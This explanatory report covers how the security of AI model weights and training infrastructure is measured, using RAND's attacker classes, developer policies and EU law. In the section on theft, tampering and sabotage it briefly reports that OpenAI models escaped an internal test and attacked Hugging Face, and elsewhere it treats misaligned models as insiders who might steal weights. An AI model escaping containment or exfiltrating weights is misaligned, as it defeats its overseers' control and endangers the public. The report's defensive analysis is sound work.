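# Measuring the Security of AI Training Systems and Model Weights: Standards, Metrics, Inspections and Red-Team Evidence

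## What is being protected, and what does an auditor measure?

An AI developer's security protects its models, and the systems it builds them on, from theft, tampering and sabotage. Most discussion concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Security also covers the training infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, networks, code, data stores and staff access that a developer uses to train and store a model. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that require stronger protection for more capable models, and legislators have started to write security duties for developers.

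To check the protection, an auditor (a government inspector, a hired firm, or sometimes a team inside the company) needs to know what is being protected and what could happen to it. The auditor also needs to know what evidence would establish whether the protection works, which is harder.

### Weights, and where they sit

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The weights take up terabytes of storage and fit on a few ordinary hard drives. RAND estimated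 that running the model after training cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

RAND listed five settings in which the weights need protection:

- the training cluster;
- the research environment, where staff experiment on trained models;
- internal deployment, for the company's own use;
- the public service, to which customers send requests over the internet;
- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself.

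During training, the weights are held in the chips' memory, and the training software periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint, to storage so that the run can resume after a crash. When training ends, the developer keeps a master copy and loads further copies onto the servers that answer requests.

Model weights are more exposed when a model serves the public than during training. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, while a public service runs on rented chips and shared data centres in many places. The weights on those servers also stay the same across millions of requests, so a thief who fails once can try again for the same file.

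### Why weights differ from other secrets

A cryptographic key is valuable, but it is small enough for its owner to lock inside a tamper-resistant device, and the owner can replace it after a leak. Model weights are far too large for today's key-storage devices. Replacing them means training another model, and the thief can still use the old one. Their size helps the defender a little, and RAND counted it as an advantage, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of text. An auditor can measure how long such a transfer would take.

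Copying model weights also leaves the original intact, so a stock check won't reveal the loss, and no one can recall the copy. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern models from Meta and Mistral.

Theft may go unnoticed for a long time. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. It is therefore little reassurance that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

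Something close to this happened ten months later at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it detected misuse of its internal credentials. Three days later, it reported in its first notice that it had found no sign of a model data leak, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). On 24 October the intruders reached the company's development machines through a third-party cloud provider. Fireworks noticed the same day, but did not disclose until 9 November that they had accessed parts of datasets and, for a few customers, model weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) calls these weights "incomplete" and 杨 calls them "unfinished", which could mean a fragment of a file or a checkpoint from the middle of training. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, heard of the incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the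 intruders might have reached customer data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Establishing what an intruder has read can take much longer than detecting the intruder.

The last peculiarity is that the chips have to read the weights. A developer can encrypt the file on disk and on the network, and an online RAND guide recommends both, but the machine must decrypt the weights to compute with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure with hardware that decrypts the data only inside a protected part of the processor. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank areas for further work, and confidential computing came fourth for importance, so the field evidently does not consider the problem solved. The developer also can't disconnect the machines from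 the network, because a public service has to stay online.

### The other assets

Checkpoints are the closest thing to the final weights. One from late in a training run may be nearly as useful as the final model, and a long run can leave many checkpoints in storage.

Training code and data are harder to protect than model weights, which is partly why RAND left them out of its analysis. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture (the plan for combining its numbers), and many staff need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources or commercial brokers.

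Keys and passwords matter because they give attackers access, and criminals already trade in them. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI hosting platforms that disclosed incidents in October and early November 2026, several of them aimed at customers' access keys. In one case, somebody tested a stolen key within half an hour and, on the fourth day, used it to send some 800,000 requests in 30 hours. A stolen access key lets the thief use a model at someone else's expense until the owner cancels the key. Losing the key that decrypts a weights file is more serious, because the thief can keep using a file they have already decrypted even after the key is cancelled.

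*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats research know-how as a separate asset. Better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen method can be very valuable. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method lets a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it build better models over successive generations. Know-how is also harder to audit than weights, because an auditor can list the servers that hold a weights file but not every phone call or conversation in which a researcher mentioned a training trick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably guard its weights much more heavily than its know-how, in which case a single grade for "the company's security" will mislead.

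### Theft, tampering and sabotage

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and has none of the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that legitimate companies have to deploy it carefully.

Tampering means changing the weights, or the data and code that produce them, so that the model performs worse or misbehaves in circumstances the attacker chooses. Sabotage aims to stop the work, for instance by wrecking a training run or disabling a data centre. A model may also act as an insider and steal weights or other secrets itself. This concern became more concrete in July 2026 when, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

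An auditor has to distinguish these harms because the defences differ. Limiting outgoing traffic slows down a thief but does nothing to stop someone from corrupting the training data. Comparing a file with a known good copy reveals tampering but not theft. RAND's 2024 analysis, whose five security levels have become a common yardstick, covers only theft and explicitly excludes training-data poisoning. Many of its controls would also hinder a saboteur, but a good rating on that scale should be read only as a measure of protection against theft.

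### Control, compliance, security and assurance

People use the terms control, compliance, security and assurance loosely, which causes confusion. A control is one specific safeguard, such as the encryption of stored weights. Compliance means meeting a written requirement, which typically specifies a set of controls. Security, in the sense that matters to the public, means that the attacker fails. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a claim about security is true.

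Official definitions of assurance differ in how much they require. The glossary entry *security assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several. One requires grounds for confidence that the controls are "effective in their application". Another also requires "sufficient resistance to intentional penetration", which is much more demanding because it involves an opponent who is trying to get around the controls.

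RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a compliance regime, but if a regulator turned the list for the second of RAND's five levels into law, a developer could comply fully and an engineer with legitimate access could still copy the weights and leave. The developer would have encrypted the weights, kept the keys in a management system, issued hardware login tokens, logged sensitive access, brought in outside reviewers and paid members of the public to report bugs. The threat that list was meant to address did not include insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

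Suppose the developer learns from this. It cuts the number of people with access to a handful, requires them to use a narrow interface that reduces the chance of copying, and hires first-rate testers, who fail to extract the weights. The company is now far more secure, but to convince outsiders it would have to publish designs and test results that would be useful to attackers. RAND acknowledges that organisations hold security information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". The company therefore still states only that it meets all requirements, and outsiders cannot tell that its security has improved.

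### Three objects of measurement

An auditor who examines a safeguard can measure any of three things, and it helps to be clear which. One such safeguard is a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

To check whether the control exists, the auditor reads the policy and confirms that the storage system's settings require two approvals. This is quick enough that an audit team can do it for hundreds of controls.

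To test whether the control works, the auditor requests access with only one approval and sees whether the system refuses. Three months of logs may show entries with a single name, an emergency account that skips the rule, or a second approver who agrees to everything within seconds. These checks take longer and require access to the company's systems.

An auditor can assess whether the whole system would stop a given attacker. A two-person rule can work as designed and still not stop an intruder who finds a forgotten checkpoint on a research server or bribes both approvers. RAND catalogued 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to armed break-in, and warned that strength against one category does not protect against the others. Passing tests of individual controls therefore does not show that the system is secure, because the attacker needs only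 one usable route.

NIST's guidance, in the section *2.6 assurance and trustworthiness*, defines assurance as confidence that security functions are correctly in place, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. But it leaves each organisation to define its own security requirements based on its risk tolerance. This is sensible for a firm that mainly endangers itself, but works less well where the public would bear much of the harm. RAND also observed that organisations without a shared way to calibrate threats can arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what they need.

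In December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five levels. The rating comes from two unnamed people, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* noted that the report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. If the rating is accurate, the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Whether their security is adequate therefore depends on the attacker, even though the staff, controls and evidence are the same in both cases.

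Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what it would take to secure a particular asset against an adversary of a particular capability. An auditor with only a rough idea of the adversary can establish that a control exists, and usually that it works. But the auditor can't judge, even approximately, whether the system as a whole would hold until someone has specified the adversary.

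## Which attacker should security be measured against?

A threat baseline is an agreed description of the attackers a defence must withstand. AI developers and their regulators don't share one. Many draw on a scale that RAND published in 2024, but they use different parts of it.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity", meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Each class has all the capabilities of the class below it.

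| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Who this includes | Routes scored 3 or higher, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | 3 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs | 5 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | 19 |
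| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, one year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | 29 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 36 |

The last column shows how many attack routes RAND estimates each class of operation would have at least a 40% chance of carrying out against an ordinary technology company.

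The biggest jump in that column comes at OC3. RAND puts criminal groups and insiders together at that level because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has much less money and hacking skill than a criminal group but starts with access to sensitive systems. A company that is well defended against criminal groups may still be vulnerable to insiders, so an auditor should test for both.

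The same intelligence agency can be an OC4 or an OC5 attacker, depending on how high a priority it gives the target. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Saying that a company "can withstand China" therefore means little without specifying how high a priority China gives to stealing the model.

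The budgets cover only the specific operation. A state has usually already paid for its hacking tools and listening posts, and it reuses them many times. RAND therefore warns against judging security by what an attack would cost. If a flaw in the Chrome browser sells for $500,000, that price may deter a criminal, but an agency that already has one can use it at little extra cost.

RAND also measures attackers' capacity in human labour, a measure that capable AI systems complicate. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an upcoming system, Astra, may have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One person with such a model might do the work RAND expected of a team. Anyone applying the five classes today should probably give more weight to what an attacker can do than to headcount.

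### Thirty-eight routes, and how RAND scored them

For each class, RAND estimated the feasibility of 38 ways to get closer to the weights. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%.

| Category | Routes | One example, scored from OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with an available patch; reported flaws without a full patch; single zero-days (flaws the vendor doesn't know about); a stock of zero-days | Single zero-days: 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
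| Compromising credentials | Social engineering; password cracking; exposed credentials; widening illegitimate access | Social engineering: 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Undermining access control | Encryption or login flaws; planted backdoors; code flaws; secrets that defeat a protocol | Planted backdoors: 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Bypassing security altogether | Misconfiguration; less secure copies; less secure ways to log in | Less secure copies: 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 |
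| AI-specific | Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; distillation | Prompts that trigger code: 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Entering disconnected networks; side channels, such as leaked radio signals; wiretaps | Disconnected networks: 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| Physical access | Direct access; planted portable devices; devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover | Armed break-in: 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
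| Supply chain | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information | Outside code: 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery; extortion; planting a job candidate; leverage over the organisation; access the organisation approved | Bribery: 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |

RAND scored each attack against an imagined average technology company with only basic defences, plus any defence the attack was aimed at. "Success" means a useful step towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. A score of 5 for social engineering therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model. Each score reflects the class member best at that attack, so no single OC3 attacker has every OC3 score.

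A score of 1 can still be a serious risk, because it applies to a single operation. If each operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent operations have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

RAND based the scores on interviews with 32 experts: 14 staff members of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31.) The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and argued about them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. It then settled on a rough "center of mass" of opinion, but overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when real attacks had already shown that it was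 possible.

The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and the three lower classes. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about spying, physical intrusion and suppliers. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the attackers who matter most to national security. RAND thought the estimates might be too low, partly because most state operations never become public. It also assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to use force or legal power against it would find it harder to protect itself.

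Nine routes in the table score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one state class, although RAND counts eight in its text. They include planted employees, side channels and pressure on the organisation as a whole. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore all of them, so its choice of attacker greatly affects its budget.

### From attackers to security levels

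RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each would probably stop. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

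Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND considered the minimum for a system at that level. RAND placed each measure by finding the lowest attacker class with a score above 1 on the route that the measure blocks. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Armed break-in first scores above 1 at OC4, so measures against it start at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with experts, because some measures depend on each other and an attacker may get past any single one.

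RAND expects to correct the benchmarks and calls the study a first step. Its experts largely agreed on the lists of security measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

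An auditor who writes that a company "is at SL3" should say whether this means the company has the listed measures or would stop an OC3 attacker.

### The same attacker, different targets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's five types of attacker and asked what each could do to steal research know-how. They defined five insight security levels, each of which adds measures to the corresponding level for weights. They also listed 44 attack routes. Six of these are new, including drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

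Twenty experts contributed, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The routes they rated as feasible even for amateurs (OC1) include exposed credentials, former employees and compromised outside software. These attacks require no special skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes.

The scores are not directly comparable with RAND's 2024 scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts for yes-or-no judgements and converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a high score probably reflects agreement among experts more than a particular chance of success. The researchers also compared the attackers' perceived strength with that of the proposed defences, and used the gaps to adjust the levels. Several experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of costly physical protection, while most from intelligence backgrounds thought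 it essential against states.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, assumes an OC5 attacker, which means about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. But it takes a broader view of what they might want. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs as well as weights, and aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. It also counts a misaligned AI model as a distinct kind of insider, although the first draft has no measures specifically for it. The group would apply different parts of a US government standard for secure facilities depending on whether a developer fears only theft of weights and keys or also sabotage.

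A threat baseline therefore has to specify the asset and the harm along with the attacker.

### Putting a number on "likely"

RAND doesn't specify what probability it means by "likely". One participant in an online forum suggested calling a system state-proof if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years, and said this roughly matched SL5. By "top-priority" they meant one of the state's three most important cyberattacks of the year.

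This is a clear improvement on "likely", because it specifies an attacker, an outcome and a period, and shows how much risk remains. If two states each make such an effort independently, the chance that both fail is 0.8² to 0.9², or 64 to 81%. If a single state keeps trying at the same rate for five years, the chance that it never succeeds is 0.8^2.5 to 0.9^2.5, or about 57 to 77%. A regulator might find those odds unacceptable for a very dangerous model.

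Another participant, who had worked in formal security, objected that nobody can protect a file in daily use from such an effort for two years with 80% confidence. In this person's experience, companies asked for high assurance, refused the only measures that would provide it, then adopted a weak substitute and called it equivalent. The participant's deeper objection was that documents with security levels tend to treat security as enforcing a policy. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't protect against something the policy had overlooked, and it isn't obvious that anyone can write a perfect policy.

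The objection about policy is largely right about benchmarks, since an auditor who checks off RAND's list measures compliance with the list. It applies less to the definitions of the levels, which concern whether the attacker fails. The probabilistic definition also avoids the problem, but no auditor can test it directly. To show with 95% confidence that top-priority efforts fail at least 80% of the time, an auditor would need to watch 14 independent efforts fail in a row, or 29 to show that they fail at least 90% of the time. The probability therefore has to be estimated from expert judgement and indirect evidence. A numerical estimate is still worth asking for, because two experts who both say "likely" may mean 55% and 95%.

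### The attackers that companies name

Anthropic has described the attackers it defends against in unusual detail, and its descriptions have changed. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic tested whether its third tier of security, the ASL-3 standard, left a model "highly protected against non-state attackers". It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It had also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and on 14 May 2025 it widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The same month, Anthropic applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as senior as a member of the research leadership.

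The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now. For models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons, or automate AI research, it recommends that the industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

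The recommendation for automated research contains some tension. Anthropic wants a strong argument that theft won't help anyone, even teams backed by top-tier states, cause catastrophic harm. But SL4 is meant to stop only most of these states' standard operations, and a model that can automate AI research seems a likely target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that security should match the strongest plausible attacker, excluding those bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. The right level of security would therefore depend on diplomacy as well as engineering.

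OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases safeguards on what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, a critic asked the company to discuss which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on security and calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach. Axios reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

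The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security generally aligned with RAND's SL2 for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

| Developer or group | Attackers it names, or the basis for its tiers | What it excludes or leaves open |
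|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard, 2025 | Non-state attackers | States that target it specifically, about ten groups with state-level resources, sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| Anthropic, recommendations for the industry, February 2026 | For novel weapons, well-resourced groups; for automated research, also teams backed by top-tier states and insiders up to the chief executive | Attackers bound by a credible safety regime; no promise to meet the recommendations alone |
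| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tiers set by model capability, "High" and "Critical" | The attacker that each tier implies |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on capability | Top-priority state operations |
| Thiergart and colleagues, draft for SL5, March 2026 | OC5 attackers; misaligned models as insiders | Measures specific to misaligned models; each organisation decides which of its models qualify |

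Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned for very different attackers when securing the same kind of model, one that helps people without much expertise make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aimed to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups. Google DeepMind recommended SL2, which is designed for opportunistic attacks and doesn't cover insiders. Both companies could pass an audit against their own policies, but the results wouldn't show which one was safer.

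### The nuclear alternative

Nuclear regulators describe an attacker, called the design basis threat, that an operator's security system must be able to defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the term for the characteristics of the insiders and outsiders against whom an operator designs and evaluates its protection.

In its regulations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an outline of the attackers that nuclear plants must defend against. It describes power plant saboteurs as well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They may attack in several groups and have inside help. The outline also covers truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC shares more sensitive details, such as the number of attackers, only with authorised people. Inspectors can then judge every plant against the same opponent, partly through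 mock attacks, and the public can still see what kind of opponent it is.

The hardest disputes concern where the operator's duty ends and the state's begins. Under a rule dating from the 1960s, US nuclear plant operators don't have to defend their plants against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. After the attacks of September 2001, critics wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make operators defend against attacks by aircraft. The NRC refused when it revised its security requirements in 2007, arguing that private guards cannot reasonably defend against such attacks and that the military and the aviation authorities should. The consumer group Public Citizen, the State of New York and others challenged the decision, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2009.

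The NRC's method of choosing the attacker was also disputed. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the way NRC staff sought industry's views on a draft created the appearance that industry had influenced the threat assessment. It also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. If a regulator chooses the attacker based on what a company can afford to stop, the design basis threat begins to reflect the company's budget.

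This model is hard to apply to AI because US nuclear law leaves defense against foreign states to the government, and those are the attackers that most worry people in AI security. An AI developer with the same exemption could limit its defenses to attackers up to OC3, but one without it would have to defend against foreign states, which other vital industries apparently can't do. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure.

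The developer and the government could divide the security tasks between them, instead of each taking responsibility for different attackers. The developer would isolate its networks and limit access, for example, while the government vetted staff and shared intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, and suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers as ways to involve the state. In case studies of compliance regimes in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and other sectors, RAND found that security requirements work only alongside capable institutions, verification and enforcement, so a regulator would need these as well as a good description of the attacker.

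### Four ways to proceed without agreement

The least demanding option is to let each developer name the attackers and have an auditor check the claim. The developer knows its systems best, but it has an incentive to choose attackers it can already stop. When Anthropic excluded more insiders from ASL-3 just before applying the standard, it made the standard easier to meet, whatever its reasons were. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic had published the exclusions. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure, though the developer would still decide how much security is enough.

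Another option is to set security tiers by model capability, as in the "if-then" commitments on which Anthropic built its original policy, which require stricter protection if a model can do something dangerous. This directs spending to the models whose theft would hurt the public most, but developers can't always tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. When developers can't rule it out, they can protect the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed it.

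The more serious objection to capability tiers is that they describe the damage someone could do with a stolen model, but not who might steal it. A state might want a model for its commercial value long before the model could help anyone build a weapon. Defenders of the tiers can reply that public rules should focus on harm to the public, and that a company will protect its commercial secrets anyway. But an auditor still cannot test a company's security until someone decides which attacker "High" or "Critical" implies.

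A government could decide which attacker to measure against by setting a classified baseline. Intelligence agencies know about operations that companies and academics never hear of, which is an advantage given how much RAND's experts disagreed about OC4 and OC5. But outsiders couldn't check whether the baseline was demanding enough, or whether companies had lobbied to weaken it. A developer with data centres in several countries might also face several baselines, written by governments that spy on one another. Governments could address some of these problems with the nuclear compromise, publishing the class of attacker, the assets and the harms while keeping only the numbers and methods secret. Of the four options, a government baseline comes closest to a shared answer on how much security is enough, but it depends on the government being willing to say where its own responsibility starts.

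In the meantime, auditors can measure how many people can copy the weights, how many copies exist, and how quickly staff notice an unusual transfer. These matter whoever the attacker is. RAND's attacker classes are cumulative, so more capable attackers can also exploit any weakness that an amateur can. A fair criticism is that such measurements never establish when security is good enough, and RAND's experts couldn't agree on the targets either. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data.

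The measurements can still show whether a developer's security is improving and expose failures that would be unacceptable whichever attacker is used as the baseline. For example, if a company cannot say how many copies of its weights exist, an auditor can record a serious weakness without first deciding whether the likely thief is an employee or a foreign state.

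## What do current laws require, and what do they leave undefined?

The EU's rules on securing AI models include a long list of specific measures, but they let each developer name the attackers it will defend against. The main US state laws are shorter and mostly require developers to have safeguards or describe them. Under any of these laws, an auditor would have to define much that the law leaves undefined before reaching a verdict.

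### "Adequate" protection under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the EU market. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The security duty is a single clause, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. It requires the developer to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't define "adequate".

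The Act's preamble gives a little guidance. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft as risks to consider, and weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as assets to secure. It doesn't specify an attacker or a standard, and it calls only for measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

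The Act also leaves unclear when the duty starts. According to the preamble, protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle, "if appropriate". But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A finished model is as useful to a thief before release as after it, so an auditor needs to know whether the law covers the model before release.

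Developers can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request). A developer that meets that standard would be legally presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duty. A developer that uses neither has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

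### The Security Goal

The current code is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the best-known holdout, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

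Under the security commitment, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also account for the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

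The Code doesn't mention foreign states by name here. A developer that expects a state to attack has to include it in its Security Goal, but the Code doesn't explain whose expectation counts or how capable an attacker to assume. It also doesn't specify how capable the insiders should be. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded sophisticated insiders, and a Security Goal that did the same would arguably still include "insider threats".

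Signatories' security must keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable", and they promise not to proceed with a model whose risks aren't. This limits how modest a security goal can be. If theft by a foreign state would create an unacceptable risk, the goal must cover attacks by states. However, the developer also writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office can disagree but has no published threshold to cite.

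The security commitment doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption, which could matter more over time, makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But it includes no test of inferiority, and a model that is worse than a public one at most tasks can still be better at designing viruses. An auditor would have to compare the models on dangerous capabilities, and repeat the comparison whenever a stronger public model came out.

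### What the Code specifies, and where it stops

An appendix to the Code lists the measures. A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. An auditor therefore shouldn't fail a developer just because a measure is missing.

| Area | What the appendix asks for | What an auditor would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
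| Copies of the weights | A registry of every device and location that stores them; alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device | How to look for copies that the registry omits |
| Encryption | At least 256-bit security in storage and transport; keys kept on a dedicated security chip; confidential computing "as appropriate" | When confidential computing is appropriate |
| Access | Explicit authorisation, multi-factor login, checks at least every six months, a limit on how many people have direct access | How many people are too many |
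| Outgoing data | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output | What rate is low enough |
| Insiders, including AI models | Background checks, training, isolated environments around models, checks of training data for tampering | How thorough the checks are, and whether the isolation holds |
| Premises | Entry for required staff only; regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices | How often, and by whom |

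The few numbers in the appendix concern the easier questions. Checking that encryption has 256-bit security only requires reading a setting, and the result would rarely decide whether a theft succeeds, because thieves usually look for a key or a logged-in employee instead of breaking the cipher. The appendix sets no number for the limit on output, which determines how quickly weights can be stolen. Two terabytes of weights would leave the network in under six hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, giving the security team far more time to notice.

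The appendix also calls for much stronger protection of some assets than others. Its detailed measures apply to "unreleased model parameters", the Code's term for weights that the developer hasn't published. Algorithms, which the Act's preamble mentions alongside weights, are covered only by the general measures, such as strong passwords, email filtering and software updates. A developer could follow the appendix and still have weak protection for its research know-how.

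### How the Code expects developers to check themselves

Signatories must "obtain assurance that their security mitigations meet the Security Goal". The appendix lists independent security reviews, red-teaming (attacks by authorised testers), rewards for members of the public who report flaws, tests of staff integrity, and tools and staff to detect and respond to intruders. This rightly requires developers to check whether their measures work in practice against the attackers they have named.

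But the Code defines these requirements loosely. It calls for outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and in practice the developer is the first to judge its own expertise. It requires "frequent" red-teaming but sets no interval, scope or minimum skill for the testers, so a week-long test of the office network and a six-month attempt to steal the weights could both count.

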